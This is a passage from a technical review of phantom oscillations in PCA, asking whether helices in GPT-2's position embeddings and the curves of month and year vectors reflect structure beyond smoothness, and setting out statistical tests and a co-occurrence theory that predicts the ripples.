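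If similarity fades too quickly, the loops disappear. In simulations of 1,000 steps, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that with a pull of 0.0001, the curves were almost identical to those of a random walk with no pull. A pull of 0.001 visibly distorted them, and a pull of 0.1 made them unrecognizable. The slow waves then have nearly equal expected variances, so random variation determines their order and mixes them.

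The pull could also explain the sphere that Gibson found in GPT-2's position table. In high dimensions, a random walk with such a pull moves outwards until the pull balances the random steps, then wanders indefinitely at a distance of about $1/\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}$ step lengths from the origin, whereas in low dimensions it keeps returning to the origin. For $\alpha = 0.01$, the distance is about seven step lengths, and the walk reaches it after some fifty steps. A smooth sequence with no other design can thus have vectors of irregular length at the start and nearly constant length afterwards, much as GPT-2's table does. Near-constant norms may still help the model, but their presence is weak evidence that training produced them for that reason.

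### Phantom oscillations

Maxwell Shinn named the general effect in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2023), written with neuroscience in mind. A phantom oscillation is a wave in the principal components of data that do not oscillate. Shinn gives two causes, smoothness and shifts. Recordings of brain activity tend to have both, because signals change gradually over time or across neighbouring tissue, and a brief response may start earlier in one recording than in another.

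In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) took a list of 250 random numbers, constant in blocks of five, and made 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount with the end wrapping round to the start. PCA on the copies gave sine and cosine waves. The original list had no regular pattern of repetition, but random shifting makes every position equivalent, so the covariance of two positions depends only on the distance between them and the ring calculation applies.

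Shifted copies of a signal can put the waves in a different order than smoothness does. Each wave's variance is the strength of its frequency in the original signal, so the leading wave need not be the slowest. If most of the signal's strength is at seven cycles, a seven-cycle pair comes first. A position table would behave this way if its columns were shifted copies of a single profile, for example if each column had a bump over a different stretch of text. The place cells of Dordek and colleagues have this structure, with each cell giving the same response around a different location.

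Dyer and Kording's commentary on Shinn's paper compares PCA on smooth signals to a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and discards fast ones. Very different datasets can therefore have similar leading components. Dyer and Kording suggest methods that make fewer assumptions than PCA, but they don't consider these safe either. One of their examples is jPCA, a PCA variant that neuroscientists use to look for rotations in neural activity. It can find rotations in data that have none. Fitting a helix to number vectors carries a similar risk, because a procedure that searches for the best helix will always return one.

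Researchers have seen this effect repeatedly. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* recounts that a 1994 book on human genetics reported periodic patterns in PCA of genetic data, and that Novembre and Stephens explained in 2008 how they arise. A 2016 paper on the training of neural networks reported Lissajous curves that its author found hard to explain. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein later recorded the weights of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters, during training. Their PCA plots looked almost the same as those of a random walk, apart from extra variance along the first component.

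*The purposeful drunkard* describes a similar mistake. Plotting the top two components of a random sampling procedure gave a neat curve, and the writer and a colleague, Nina Panickssery, concluded that the sampler must have a hidden bias in some direction. Every other measurement suggested that it had none. The writer later ran PCA on a plain random walk and recognized the shape.

Dismissing every such curve as an artifact can also be a mistake. A commenter on that post argues that when a process develops in stages, the first component tends to track progress through them, and the turning point of the second tends to fall near the midpoint of development. The commenter has only a partial proof and advises caution. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) plots small transformers over the course of training and warns that turning points in such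 plots can be Lissajous artifacts. It treats the trend in its own plots as meaningful only because the models' loss on unfamiliar kinds of data, measured separately, is consistent with it.

### What a helix with several turns requires

In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and lower-frequency components explain more variance, as *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) notes in summarizing Shinn. A helix differs because two of its coordinates have the same frequency and similar variance. The condition for getting such a pair comes from a mathematical derivation, not an experiment.

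Suppose similarity itself oscillates with distance, so that $c(d) = r^2\cos\omega d$. The angle-difference formula gives

$$r^2\cos\omega(i-j) = r^2\cos\omega i\,\cos\omega j + r^2\sin\omega i\,\sin\omega j.$$

The similarity matrix is then the sum of a part built from a cosine wave and a part built from a sine wave. It has only two principal components, and if the sequence covers several turns, each explains about half the variance. Plotted against each other, they form a circle of radius $r$. Adding a coordinate that advances steadily turns the circle into a helix. Smoothness produces roughly such a coordinate, since the first principal component of a random walk advances from one end of the walk to the other.

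A three-dimensional plot shows a regular coil of four turns only if two four-cycle waves are among the first three components. Smoothness alone doesn't produce this pair. When similarity simply fades with distance, $\lambda(\theta)$ falls as frequency rises, so slower waves take up the leading components. In a random walk, the four-cycle wave is the eighth component and explains less than 1% of the variance. The nearest waves complete three and a half and four and a half cycles, so it has no matching partner. The coil requires a peak in $\lambda$ at four cycles, and a strong peak there requires similarity to rise and fall about four times over the length of the sequence.

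The word "strong" matters because a fading similarity with a sharp corner can produce small extra peaks. If similarity falls in a straight line to zero and stays there, the largest extra peak is about 5% as high as the main one. An oscillation that dies out quickly gives a broad peak, which spreads the variance over several neighbouring frequencies and blurs the coil.

The autocorrelation of a random walk doesn't oscillate at all. With the average vector subtracted and $x = d/n$ for distance as a fraction of the sequence's length, the distances give

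$$C(d) \propto \tfrac16 - \tfrac23 x + \tfrac13 x^2.$$

This falls from start to finish, crossing zero at 29% of the length, or about 300 positions in a table of 1,024. A single dip below zero is therefore no sign of periodicity, but a random walk doesn't, on average, produce repeated rises and falls.

Neighbouring principal components far down a random walk's list have roughly equal frequency and variance, so finding two such waves is not enough to identify a helix. The tenth and eleventh, for example, complete 5 and 5½ cycles, and their variances differ by only about a fifth. Plotted against each other, they go around the centre about five times. But the two waves start in step and end in opposition, so they are a quarter-cycle apart only around the middle. The coil is round there and flattens towards a line at both ends. The waves of a true helix stay a quarter-cycle apart throughout,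 which the statistical tests described later can check directly.

Equal frequencies are weak evidence of structure beyond smoothness in two situations. The first is a closed ring, such as the months or the remainders after division by a fixed number, where similarity between neighbours all the way round is enough to produce sine and cosine pairs. The second is a coil with only about one turn, because an open random walk produces a similar shape.

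By this criterion, the strongest evidence so far about GPT-2's table is that the similarity of two rows repeatedly rises and falls with the distance between them. Finnveden found this pattern, and Luo and Love later found it across all sizes of GPT-2. It is stronger evidence than the three-dimensional plot or the 90% figure. A table with this pattern isn't just smooth, although the pattern may come from the statistics of its training text.

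ALBERT base v2 is a clearer case, because its ten dominant components include the pair of waves with 49 cycles. In a random walk, a wave with 49 cycles would be the 98th component and account for about 0.006% of the variance.

Number vectors can depart from the phantom pattern even more clearly. *From Neurons to Neutrons* examines a network trained on nuclear physics that learns a vector for each possible number of protons in an atomic nucleus. The first two components separate even numbers from odd ones, so consecutive integers lie on opposite sides of the plot and similarity alternates with every step. This is a wave with a period of 2, the fastest possible for a list of integers. If the vectors varied smoothly, that wave would come last among the components.

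## Tests that separate a helix from mere smoothness

Six tests can help show whether a plotted helix reflects more than gradual change. The first three in the table compare the real vectors with surrogate data, and the real vectors pass if they stand out from nearly all the surrogates. The other three measure the real vectors directly.

| Test | What it keeps | What it removes | What a pass shows |
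|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled order | The set of vectors | All smoothness | Order matters in some way |
| Random walk or smooth noise | Typical length and step size | Any pattern in similarity beyond gradual fading | More than smoothness between neighbours |
| Surrogates with the full autocorrelation | Similarity at every distance | The alignment of waves with one another | Structure that autocorrelation does not determine |
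| Search for a matched pair of waves | The real vectors | Nothing | Two components form a circle |
| Refitting and prediction | Part of the sequence | The rest of it | The period does not depend on the range analysed |
| Linear shift map | The real vectors | Nothing | One rule carries every point to the next |

### Shuffling is too weak

Shuffling the rows of a position table changes the order of the points in a PCA plot but not their locations. Any smooth sequence of rows passes a comparison with its shuffled version, whether or not it contains a helix. The blog post *Exploring Position Embeddings* (2026) uses this kind of control on GPT-2, comparing the cosine similarities in its position table with those in a shuffled version. Luo and Love compared their neuroscience models with a randomly initialized one, which is about as lenient a test because random rows aren't smooth either.

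Psychologists have used the same weak control to argue that human attention switches rhythmically between objects, several times a second. They measured how often people detected a faint target at different delays after a cue, then compared peaks in the frequency spectrum with those in time-shuffled data. *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure* (Brookshire, 2022) simulated such experiments with accuracy following a random walk. Two standard shuffling analyses falsely detected a rhythm in 46% and 84% of the simulations. When the simulated results were instead compared with smooth noise fitted to the data, the false-positive rate was 4%, close to the intended 5%. Brookshire also reanalysed published datasets with the better methods and found no evidence of rhythms.

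The better methods also miss real rhythms, especially slow or weak ones. Neither of the two that Brookshire tried could reliably find a rhythm near the lowest frequency the experiments could resolve. A helix with only one or two turns is hard to detect for the same reason, so failing a noise test would not prove that the helix is absent.

### Smooth noise with the same step size

Climate researchers worked on this problem in the 1990s. Allen and Robertson (1996), in *Distinguishing modulated oscillations from coloured noise in multivariate datasets*, pointed out that some simple kinds of coloured noise (random variation in which successive values resemble each other) have wave-like principal components without oscillating. They tested whether the real data had more variance along a wave-like direction than such noise would have. They applied this test to year-to-year changes in the surface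 temperature of the tropical Pacific.

The test carries over to position vectors easily. The simplest smooth noise keeps a fraction $\varphi$ of the previous vector and adds a random step, so its similarity fades as $C(d) = \varphi^d C(0)$. If $s^2$ is the average squared distance between neighbours in the real table, then $s^2 \approx 2(C(0) - C(1))$, and the noise matches the table when

$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{s^2}{2C(0)}.$$

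For example, if a typical step is a seventh of a typical vector's length, $\varphi$ is about 0.99 and similarity fades over roughly 100 positions. One then generates a thousand surrogate tables, runs PCA on each separately, and compares the results with those from the real table. Each surrogate needs its own PCA because the real table's components are the directions in which that table varies most, so any surrogate would appear to vary less along them.

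Matching only the step size can produce a false positive if the real vectors contain jitter. Suppose 90% of the squared length comes from a slow drift that fades over 1,000 positions, and the other 10% is independent noise in each row. Neighbouring rows then have a similarity of about 0.9, so the matched surrogates fade over only about nine positions. The real table would have far more slow variation than its surrogates and would pass the test even though it contains no oscillation. It is safer to fit the fading at several distances and look for a peak that stands above both slower and faster waves. One of Brookshire's two methods, borrowed from climate science, does something similar by smoothing away narrow peaks before estimating the background noise.

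The share of variance in the leading components is a poor statistic to compare. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) studies PCA on large sets of drifting series, such as economic data, that have no common factors. A few components still absorb nearly all the variation, and the standard criteria for counting factors indicate that a few exist. After the supposed factors are removed, a standard test for drift often suggests that little drift remains, as if the factors had caused it.

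### Surrogates that keep the whole autocorrelation

A stricter control preserves the similarity at every distance. The usual method is phase randomization, which *A generalized scaling law reveals synchrony-driven reorganization of brain dynamics* describes for brain recordings. This method takes the Fourier transform of a series, randomizes the phases of its waves while keeping their amplitudes, and transforms back. The new series has the same power spectrum and therefore the same circular autocorrelation, which treats the series as a ring whose end joins its start.

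For a position table, one would do this to each of the 768 columns. If every column gets its own random phases, the procedure destroys the relations between columns, as *Frequency-Resolved Dynamic Functional Connectivity Reveals Scale-Stable Features of Connectivity-States* notes for brain signals. It seems natural to expect the helix to disappear as well, but it mostly survives. Take a wave that advances by an angle $\theta$ per position and has amplitude $A_c$ in column $c$. With random phases, its contribution to the similarity of positions $i$ and $j$, added up over many columns, is close to

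$$\tfrac12 \sum_c A_c^2 \,\cos\theta(i-j).$$

This is the similarity of points on a circle, so a strong wave in the real table becomes a strong circle in the surrogates. The procedure also creates circles from an open random walk, which has none, by turning its single waves into sine and cosine pairs.

A control that kept the similarities exactly would be useless for testing the shape, because the similarity matrix determines the PCA plot. In a related result, Park (2024), *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, shows that when every site in a physical system is equivalent, the PCA eigenvalues are tied to the Fourier transform of the sampled configurations, so PCA mostly repeats the information in the Fourier spectrum.

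A helix that does not stand out from these surrogates is therefore a consequence of the autocorrelation, not an artifact, but we still need to explain why the autocorrelation oscillates. The cause could be the training text, something useful to the model, or an accident of training, and comparison with surrogates cannot show which.

Surrogates that preserve each series' spectrum are better suited to testing whether many series share a signal. *Data-driven denoising in spinal cord fMRI with principal component analysis* uses 500 surrogate datasets to decide how many components of scanner noise to retain. A component is retained only if it explains more variance than series with the same spectra but unrelated timing would produce by chance.

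### Matched waves and stable periods

Neighbouring components of a random walk can resemble the matched pair of waves in a helix, so the comparison has to follow the two waves along the whole sequence. Scale both to a height of 1 and let $r$ be the distance from the centre when one is plotted against the other. On a circle, $r^2$ is always 1. For components $k$ and $k+1$ of a random walk, at a fraction $x$ of the way along,

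$$r^2 = 1 + \cos\big((2k+1)\pi x\big)\cos(\pi x).$$

$r^2$ swings between about 0.3 and 1.7 a quarter of the way along, and between almost 0 and almost 2 near the ends. These swings come twice per turn, whereas a real coil lying on a sphere would narrow gradually.

Another test is to run PCA on a different range of positions and see whether the period, in tokens, changes. The period of a true helix stays the same. Component $k$ of a random walk makes $k$ half-cycles over any range, so cutting the range from 1,024 positions to 512 halves its period.

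One can also fit the helix formula to some positions and predict the others. The omitted positions should form a block much longer than the distance over which similarity fades, such as the last 300 positions, because any smooth curve through the neighbours would predict scattered positions well. The prediction should be more accurate than both a guess that the vectors do not change across the block and the same procedure applied to smooth noise.

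### One linear map from each point to the next

The most direct test of a helix is whether a single linear rule maps every point to the next. On a circle, that rule is a fixed rotation, as in the look-back argument. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) derives this rotation for the original transformer's fixed sines and cosines. For the coordinate that advances along a helix, the rule adds a constant at each step.

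The components of a random walk are cosines with different frequencies, as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed. Shifting one of them gives

$$\cos\theta(t+1) = \cos\theta\,\cos\theta t - \sin\theta\,\sin\theta t,$$

and the result includes a sine. In a helix, the other coordinate of the circle supplies it, but none of the random walk's other components does so exactly. No linear map can therefore carry every point of the curve to the next.

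However, an approximate linear map can come close even for a random walk, because a sine over a finite range resembles a mixture of cosines with neighbouring frequencies. In the first three components of an ideal random walk, the best linear rule with a constant term for predicting each step from the current position explains about 95% of the variance of the steps along the first component, 98% along the second, and 64% along the third. For a true helix, such a rule predicts every step exactly. The difference is mainly in the third component, which is fitted less well because the fourth is missing.

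The test is useful only if it predicts the steps between positions. Predicting the next position works well for any smooth curve, because the next position is nearly the same as the current one. With 1,024 positions, the rule above would explain over 99.99% of the variance of the third component. The map should be fitted in a few dimensions, because in all 768 dimensions a linear map can send 768 linearly independent vectors anywhere. It should then be tested on positions left out of the fit. Another check is to apply the one-token map 100 times and compare the result with a map fitted directly to a shift of 100 tokens, since a false rule accumulates errors that a real rotation does not.

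Curves other than helices can pass too, including a straight line and a parabola, the latter because $(n+1)^2 = n^2 + 2n + 1$. To identify a helix, one must therefore also check that the fitted map contains a rotation by a fixed angle. Passing shows only that an attention head could look back a fixed distance with one set of weights. Interventions are needed to show that a model performs such a shift, as they have shown for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

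The closest published work on learned position vectors seems to be Ravishankar and Søgaard's *The Impact of Positional Encodings on Multilingual Compression* (2021). They trained small BERT models on English together with an artificial language, made by renumbering the English vocabulary and, in most cases, changing the word order. Several coordinates of the learned position vectors, plotted over 32 positions, looked roughly like sine waves. They suggest that training on languages with different word orders favours vectors for which a linear map can perform each fixed shift in position, and they propose a way to measure this property. The plots alone are weak support, because smooth noise can also resemble a sine wave over 32 positions.

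### Two neural networks tested against noise

Researchers have compared apparent waves in neural networks with noise in at least two cases, both outside language models. *From Neurons to Neutrons* considers whether the helix in its nuclear-physics network might be a phantom oscillation and gives two reasons to think otherwise. The first is that the network performs nearly as well using only the leading components of its internal vectors. The researchers kept the first few components, set the rest to zero, and ran the remainder of the network. Its predictions of binding energy, the energy that holds a nucleus together, were nearly as good as before. This is evidence that the network uses those components, but it does not distinguish a helix from mere smoothness. The leading components of a random walk also contain most of the information about position, so a network that relied on them would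 do equally well on this test.

The other reason is that the components contain patterns unlike those expected from noise, including a split between even and odd numbers that smoothness cannot explain. That split is weaker evidence for the helix itself, because a network could separate even from odd numbers without arranging them in a coil. The researchers also fitted a helix to the part of the plot that looked most helical, so a fair noise control would have to use the most helical-looking part of each surrogate.

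The retraining experiments are more informative about the cause. The helix appeared when the network had to predict binding energy, and training it on values from a standard physics formula instead of measurements produced a similar spiral. The formula has far less detail than the measurements, so the spiral must come from broad regularities that both share.

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) ran a quantitative noise test on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with curve-detecting neurons. They trained a method that finds small groups of directions in the network's internal vectors, and one 16-dimensional group responded to curves of every orientation. As they turned an artificial curve through 360 degrees, the group's output traced a closed path. They split this path into Fourier modes, where mode 2 goes round twice each time the curve makes a full turn,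 and mode 3 three times.

Any path on a ring can be written as a sum of such modes, so Fel and colleagues needed a baseline. They kept mode 1 of the input, replaced everything else with white noise of the same energy, and passed the result through the same group of directions. White noise has no smoothness because each value is independent of the one before. The last column of the table adds the average result for a random walk that returns to its starting point, calculated from the formula for the walk's components.

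| Mode | Measured share of variance | Mode 1 plus white noise | Closed random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.9% | 65.6% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 18.3% | 0.04% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 12.0% | 0.04% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 0.04% | 3.8% |

Modes 2 and 3 exceed the white-noise baseline by factors of several hundred. This supports Fel and colleagues' conclusion that the modes come from the network rather than from noise or their method, but it does not show that the modes reflect anything more than smoothness. A smooth random path on a ring has nearly as much variance in mode 2 as the network response and more than half as much in mode 3, and a slightly less smooth path could match the measured shares more closely.

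### What the tests imply for GPT-2

No one appears to have published a comparison of GPT-2's position table with matched smooth noise, a check of its components for a matched pair of waves, or a fit of a linear shift map. The table is public and small enough that all three tests could be run on a laptop.

Only *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* reports refitting results, and they don't settle the question. Dropping the first 100 positions leaves 924, which would shorten the waves of a random walk by only about 10%, too little to notice in a three-dimensional plot. PCA on the first 100 positions alone is also inconclusive because those positions are unusual in OpenAI's models. A better test would fit PCA separately to positions 100 to 560 and positions 560 to 1,020 and check whether the period is the same.

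The best evidence is still the ringing, the repeated rise and fall of similarity with distance. It appears in every size of GPT-2, so it is unlikely to be luck. Luck could explain ringing in a single table, especially in GPT-2 small, where three directions hold most of the variance and a random path has few ways to avoid doubling back. Most of the OPT models serve as a rough natural control. Their position vectors also become less similar with distance but do not ring, so a learned table can evidently be smooth without oscillating.

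GPT-2's position vectors therefore very probably have structure beyond smoothness. The narrower claim that they form a helix, with one coordinate that changes steadily and two that oscillate a quarter-cycle apart, rests on how the plots look and is weakest for GPT-2 XL.

The cause of the ringing is also unknown. Luo and Love doubt that it reflects the hierarchical structure of text, such as sentences within paragraphs, because the peaks and troughs fall at different distances in different models. They suggest the ringing may help a model distinguish distant positions, but they did not test this.

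## Rippled curves predicted from word co-occurrence

Researchers can look in the training text for the reason a model represents some months or years more similarly than others. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months or two years appear near each other depends mainly on the time between them. From this they derived the curves seen in PCA plots of the representations, including the frequencies and relative sizes of the ripples. Nobody knows what causes the pattern of similarity between the rows of GPT-2's position table.

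### From counts to curves

Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ appear within a few words of each other. For unrelated words, $P_{ij} = P_iP_j$. The theory uses the matrix

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)},$$

which is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that appear together three times as often as chance. Word-embedding models such as word2vec learn one vector per word from these co-occurrences alone. To a good approximation, they learn the top eigenmodes of $M$: each principal component is an eigenvector of $M$ multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. $M$ therefore takes the place of the similarity matrix, and one can count it before training anything.

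Karkada and colleagues assume that $M_{ij}$ depends only on how far apart the two words are in time. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both words by the same interval leaves $M_{ij}$ unchanged. For example, $M_{ij}$ should be the same for January and February as for November and December. This is the constant-diagonal condition that makes principal components waves, but here it is a claim about language that can be checked by counting how often words co-occur.

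In Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the interval. If the whole range of dates runs from −1 to 1, the kernel is $C(d) = e^{-d/s}$, where the width $s$ is the distance over which the attraction drops to 37%. The component with wavenumber $k_n$ then has amplitude

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2s}{1 + s^2k_n^2}}.$$

For months, which form a ring, $k_n = \pi n$. For years, which form an open sequence, the permitted frequencies depend on the width $s$. The odd-numbered components satisfy $\tan k = -sk$, and the even-numbered ones satisfy a similar equation. The table gives the first six frequencies for $s = 0.5$, a value chosen only for illustration. For the years 1700 to 2020, this would mean a width of 80 years.

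| Component | $k_n$ | Cycles over the range | Amplitude $a_n$ | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 35% |
| 2 | 3.47 | 1.11 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 3 | 5.09 | 1.62 | 0.37 | 11% |
| 4 | 6.48 | 2.06 | 0.29 | 7% |
| 5 | 8.10 | 2.58 | 0.24 | 5% |
| 6 | 9.56 | 3.04 | 0.20 | 3% |

Low frequencies dominate because $a_n$ is close to $\sqrt{2/s}/k_n$ once $sk_n$ is well above 1. Doubling the frequency then halves the amplitude and quarters the variance. A plot of the first two components shows an open Lissajous curve, and later components add finer and weaker ripples.

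For months with a width of three months, the formula for twelve items assigns 56% of the variance to the first sine-cosine pair, 19% to the second and 10% to the third. In the first two components, the months form a circle. The third component can be taken as $\cos 2\theta$, which equals $x^2 - y^2$ on a unit circle, so in three dimensions the months lie on a saddle, which researchers call a Pringle.

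When $s$ is much larger than the range, $e^{-d/s}$ is almost a straight line, and the waves for years become the half-cycles of a random walk. The random walk is therefore a limiting case of this theory.

### How well the predictions fit

Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences in 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They estimated the kernel's width from these counts without using the vectors, so they predicted the curve's shape rather than fitting it. They compared this prediction with word embeddings built from the same counts and with internal vectors from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, for prompts such as "In the year 1776". In both, the months form a closed loop and the years form an open, rippled curve. The word embeddings also trace the predicted Lissajous curves for years and for the 365 calendar dates.

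Most of this comparison is visual. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) quantifies it for the months, using a smaller Wikipedia corpus of 17 million words. A kernel that depends only on the interval between months predicts the individual month-month values with an $R^2$ of 0.87. The first four components match the theory with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month labels are shuffled. Shuffling is an easy control to beat, so the angles are more informative. Successive months are typically 31° apart in the first plane and 66° apart in the second, where the theory predicts 30° and 60°.

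The mismatches between theory and data have identifiable causes. *May* lies off the circle of months in word embeddings because it is also a verb, but in Gemma it moves back when the prompt makes the meaning clear. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years. Gemma tokenizes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar vectors. The theory fits the frequencies and relative amplitudes of the waves but not their overall size, because it assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, when the real matrix has about as many negative as positive ones.

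A language model learns much more than pair counts, so its agreement with the theory needs a separate explanation. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) gives a partial explanation using a simplified model of next-token prediction. If changing the weekday in a prompt such as "Starting on Monday, when will you finish the project?" shifts the probabilities of the answers by the same number of days, the best possible vectors have a similarity matrix with the same cyclic symmetry. The proof covers cycles such as weekdays but not open sequences such as years.

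### Reading the year from the curve

A linear probe can recover the date by adding up these waves, much as a Fourier series builds a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that for a closed loop with $R$ complete sine-cosine pairs, the squared error is at most about $6/(\pi^2R)$ of the variance, or 12% with five pairs and 6% with ten. In general, the error scales as $r^{-1/D}$, where $r$ is the number of components and $D$ is 1 for time and 2 for a map.

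In a test on the years 1900 to 2020, with probes repeatedly trained on 60 randomly chosen years, the training error fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the remaining years peaked when the number of components reached the number of training years, a familiar sign of overfitting. Regularization removed the peak.

The error falls slowly for a loop because the date jumps back at the end of the cycle, and smooth waves reproduce jumps badly. For an open sequence such as years, which has no jump, the same calculation gives an error that falls as $1/r^3$, so noise in the vectors of individual years may slow the real decline. In the example in the table, the first component alone recovers 92% of the variance in the date, and the first and third together recover 98%. A linear probe should therefore be accurate on a smooth curved sequence, so its accuracy does not show that a model stores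 time along a straight line.

### Removing every pair of months

The months can form a circle even without data on their direct co-occurrence. Karkada and colleagues set all month-month entries of the Wikipedia matrix to zero, the value for unrelated words. A model with 25,000 dimensions could match every entry of the altered matrix, including the zeros. With 1,000 dimensions, the months (excluding *May*) still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely resembled the erased values.

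The information came from other seasonal words, such as *ski*, which appears more often near *December* than near *August*, and *beach*, which does the opposite. If each seasonal word is most common at a particular time of year, two such words co-occur at a rate that depends on the gap between their peaks. The eigenvalues for the season grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while erasing the month pairs changes only 144 matrix entries. With enough seasonal words, the erasure barely changes the top eigenvectors, and the months keep their positions.

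Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the months' order, but the number words from *one* to *seventeen* were not. With more helper words, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of their number. The team chose the seasonal words by how closely their vectors matched those of the months, so they were likely to help. The result still shows that the months' circle doesn't depend on text that mentions months together. It applies only to word embeddings, since nobody retrained a language model with that text removed.

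Whether word co-occurrence produces an ordered shape also depends on how many dimensions the network has. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress and then reconstruct a record of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage. The months formed a circle when the compressed layer was narrow. As the layer widened, the months' vectors became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared, while Roman numerals kept an ordered structure up to a larger width.

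### Distance along the curve

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) study the same curves, starting from the concepts they represent. They treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as hues around a colour wheel. Their main hypothesis is that the cosine similarity of the vectors for two nearby values is a smooth decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$ between the values.

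Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$ are $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$ apart. If $c \approx 1 + g'(0)\,d^2$, with $g'(0)$ negative, this distance is about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;d$. Adding up many short steps gives their theorem that the length of any path along the curve equals the length of the matching path through the concept, multiplied by a constant. This holds even though the curve can bend and ripple through many dimensions.

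They tested this on colours and calendar dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small. For dates, distance along the curve correlated with calendar distance at 0.97. For colours, they call the match only weakly plausible. The years were in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but unevenly spaced. The match improved to 0.99 when they replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. They introduced the logarithm after equal spacing failed, so it needs testing on other models.

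This conflicts with the idea that only the interval between two years matters, though Karkada and colleagues studied other models and a longer range. The two theories also differ about very short distances. With an exponential kernel, similarity there drops in proportion to $d$ rather than $d^2$, so the length of each step is proportional to $\sqrt d$. Halving $d$ would make the whole path about 1.4 times longer, as with a random walk, and the theorem would not apply. Keeping only the first few waves removes this roughness, which may be one reason Modell and colleagues generally found faithful distances only after reducing the vectors to a few components. Their own explanation is that similarity of meaning involves much more than a single distance.

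### Does smoothness explain the curves away?

The smooth noise used as a control for position tables also has an exponential autocorrelation, so year vectors that matched the formula perfectly would not stand out from that noise. On this reading, the curves reflect only smoothness. The ripples add no information once the kernel is known, and counting them is not evidence that the model rotates or computes anything.

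The opposing reading is that the model has learned the smooth similarity and that the ripples describe it exactly. The analyst builds the right similarities into smooth noise, whereas the model had to learn from text that 1847 belongs nearer to 1850 than to 1990.

Ecologists and archaeologists have long seen similar horseshoe-shaped curves in plots of this kind, and some methods remove them as a nuisance. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) compared the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives, using an exponential kernel that reduces the influence of large disagreements. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party. They show that a hidden order produces a horseshoe when only the distances between close neighbours are reliable. The shape was therefore predictable, but the order of the members along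 it was informative because it roughly followed political ideology.

The ripples may also have a function. Modell and colleagues point out that a model's next layer begins with a linear operation. From a straight line, such an operation can read only the value itself or a rescaled copy, while a curve through more dimensions also gives it access to powers of the value and other functions. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, argue that ripples are the best compromise between using few dimensions and keeping values distinguishable. Suppose each item on a ring should resemble its close neighbours and be unrelated to the rest. With one dimension per item, this is easy. In five dimensions, the best approximation keeps the constant wave and the two slowest pairs, at nearly equal strength if the neighbourhood is narrow. The similarity at angle $\theta$ is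 then proportional to

$$1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos2\theta.$$

This similarity falls from 5 at $\theta = 0$ to −1.25 at about 104°, then rises to 1 on the opposite side of the ring. The intended similarity was never negative, so the ringing comes from compressing it into five dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues got the same effect in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others.

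They list GPT-2's position table as an early example of this pattern. If they are right, the ringing in that table comes from gradual fading combined with a shortage of dimensions. It would not require periodic structure in the text or a benefit from looking back a fixed distance. GPT-2 small's table varies mostly in three directions, which seems low-dimensional enough for this explanation to apply, though nobody has tested it on that table.

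For months and years, the evidence favours treating the similarity as learned knowledge. The circle that returned after the erasure reflects what many words have in common, and the kinks at the world wars follow the content of the text. But the sceptics are right that the ripples aren't evidence of any further mechanism, since a formula with one fitted width already predicts their frequencies and relative sizes. A model also doesn't have to use a learned circle in its calculations. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B has a circle of months but works out "six months after August" by ordinary base-10 addition.

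### What the theory has not been tested on

Karkada and colleagues measured the kernel for words that name months and years. They also tested the 48 contiguous US states. A model based on map distance, with two parameters chosen by eye, reproduced the slow variation of the leading components. Modell and colleagues measured the vectors for colours but not the text statistics behind them.

Co-occurrence can't explain why position tables are smooth. Every full window of 1,024 tokens contains each position exactly once, so all pairs of positions co-occur equally often, and their counts contain no information about distance.

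The theory mentions number lines only as an example of an open sequence and gives no measurements for them. Applying it to integers is an inference, and it may not carry over unchanged. The theory assumes equal spacing, but *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) finds that logarithmic or power-law scales capture the main structure of number vectors. Number vectors also have sharp Fourier spikes at periods such as 10, which a smoothly fading kernel does not produce. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), these spikes persisted even when the training data was changed to remove the co-occurrence of numbers with text or the interaction between numbers.

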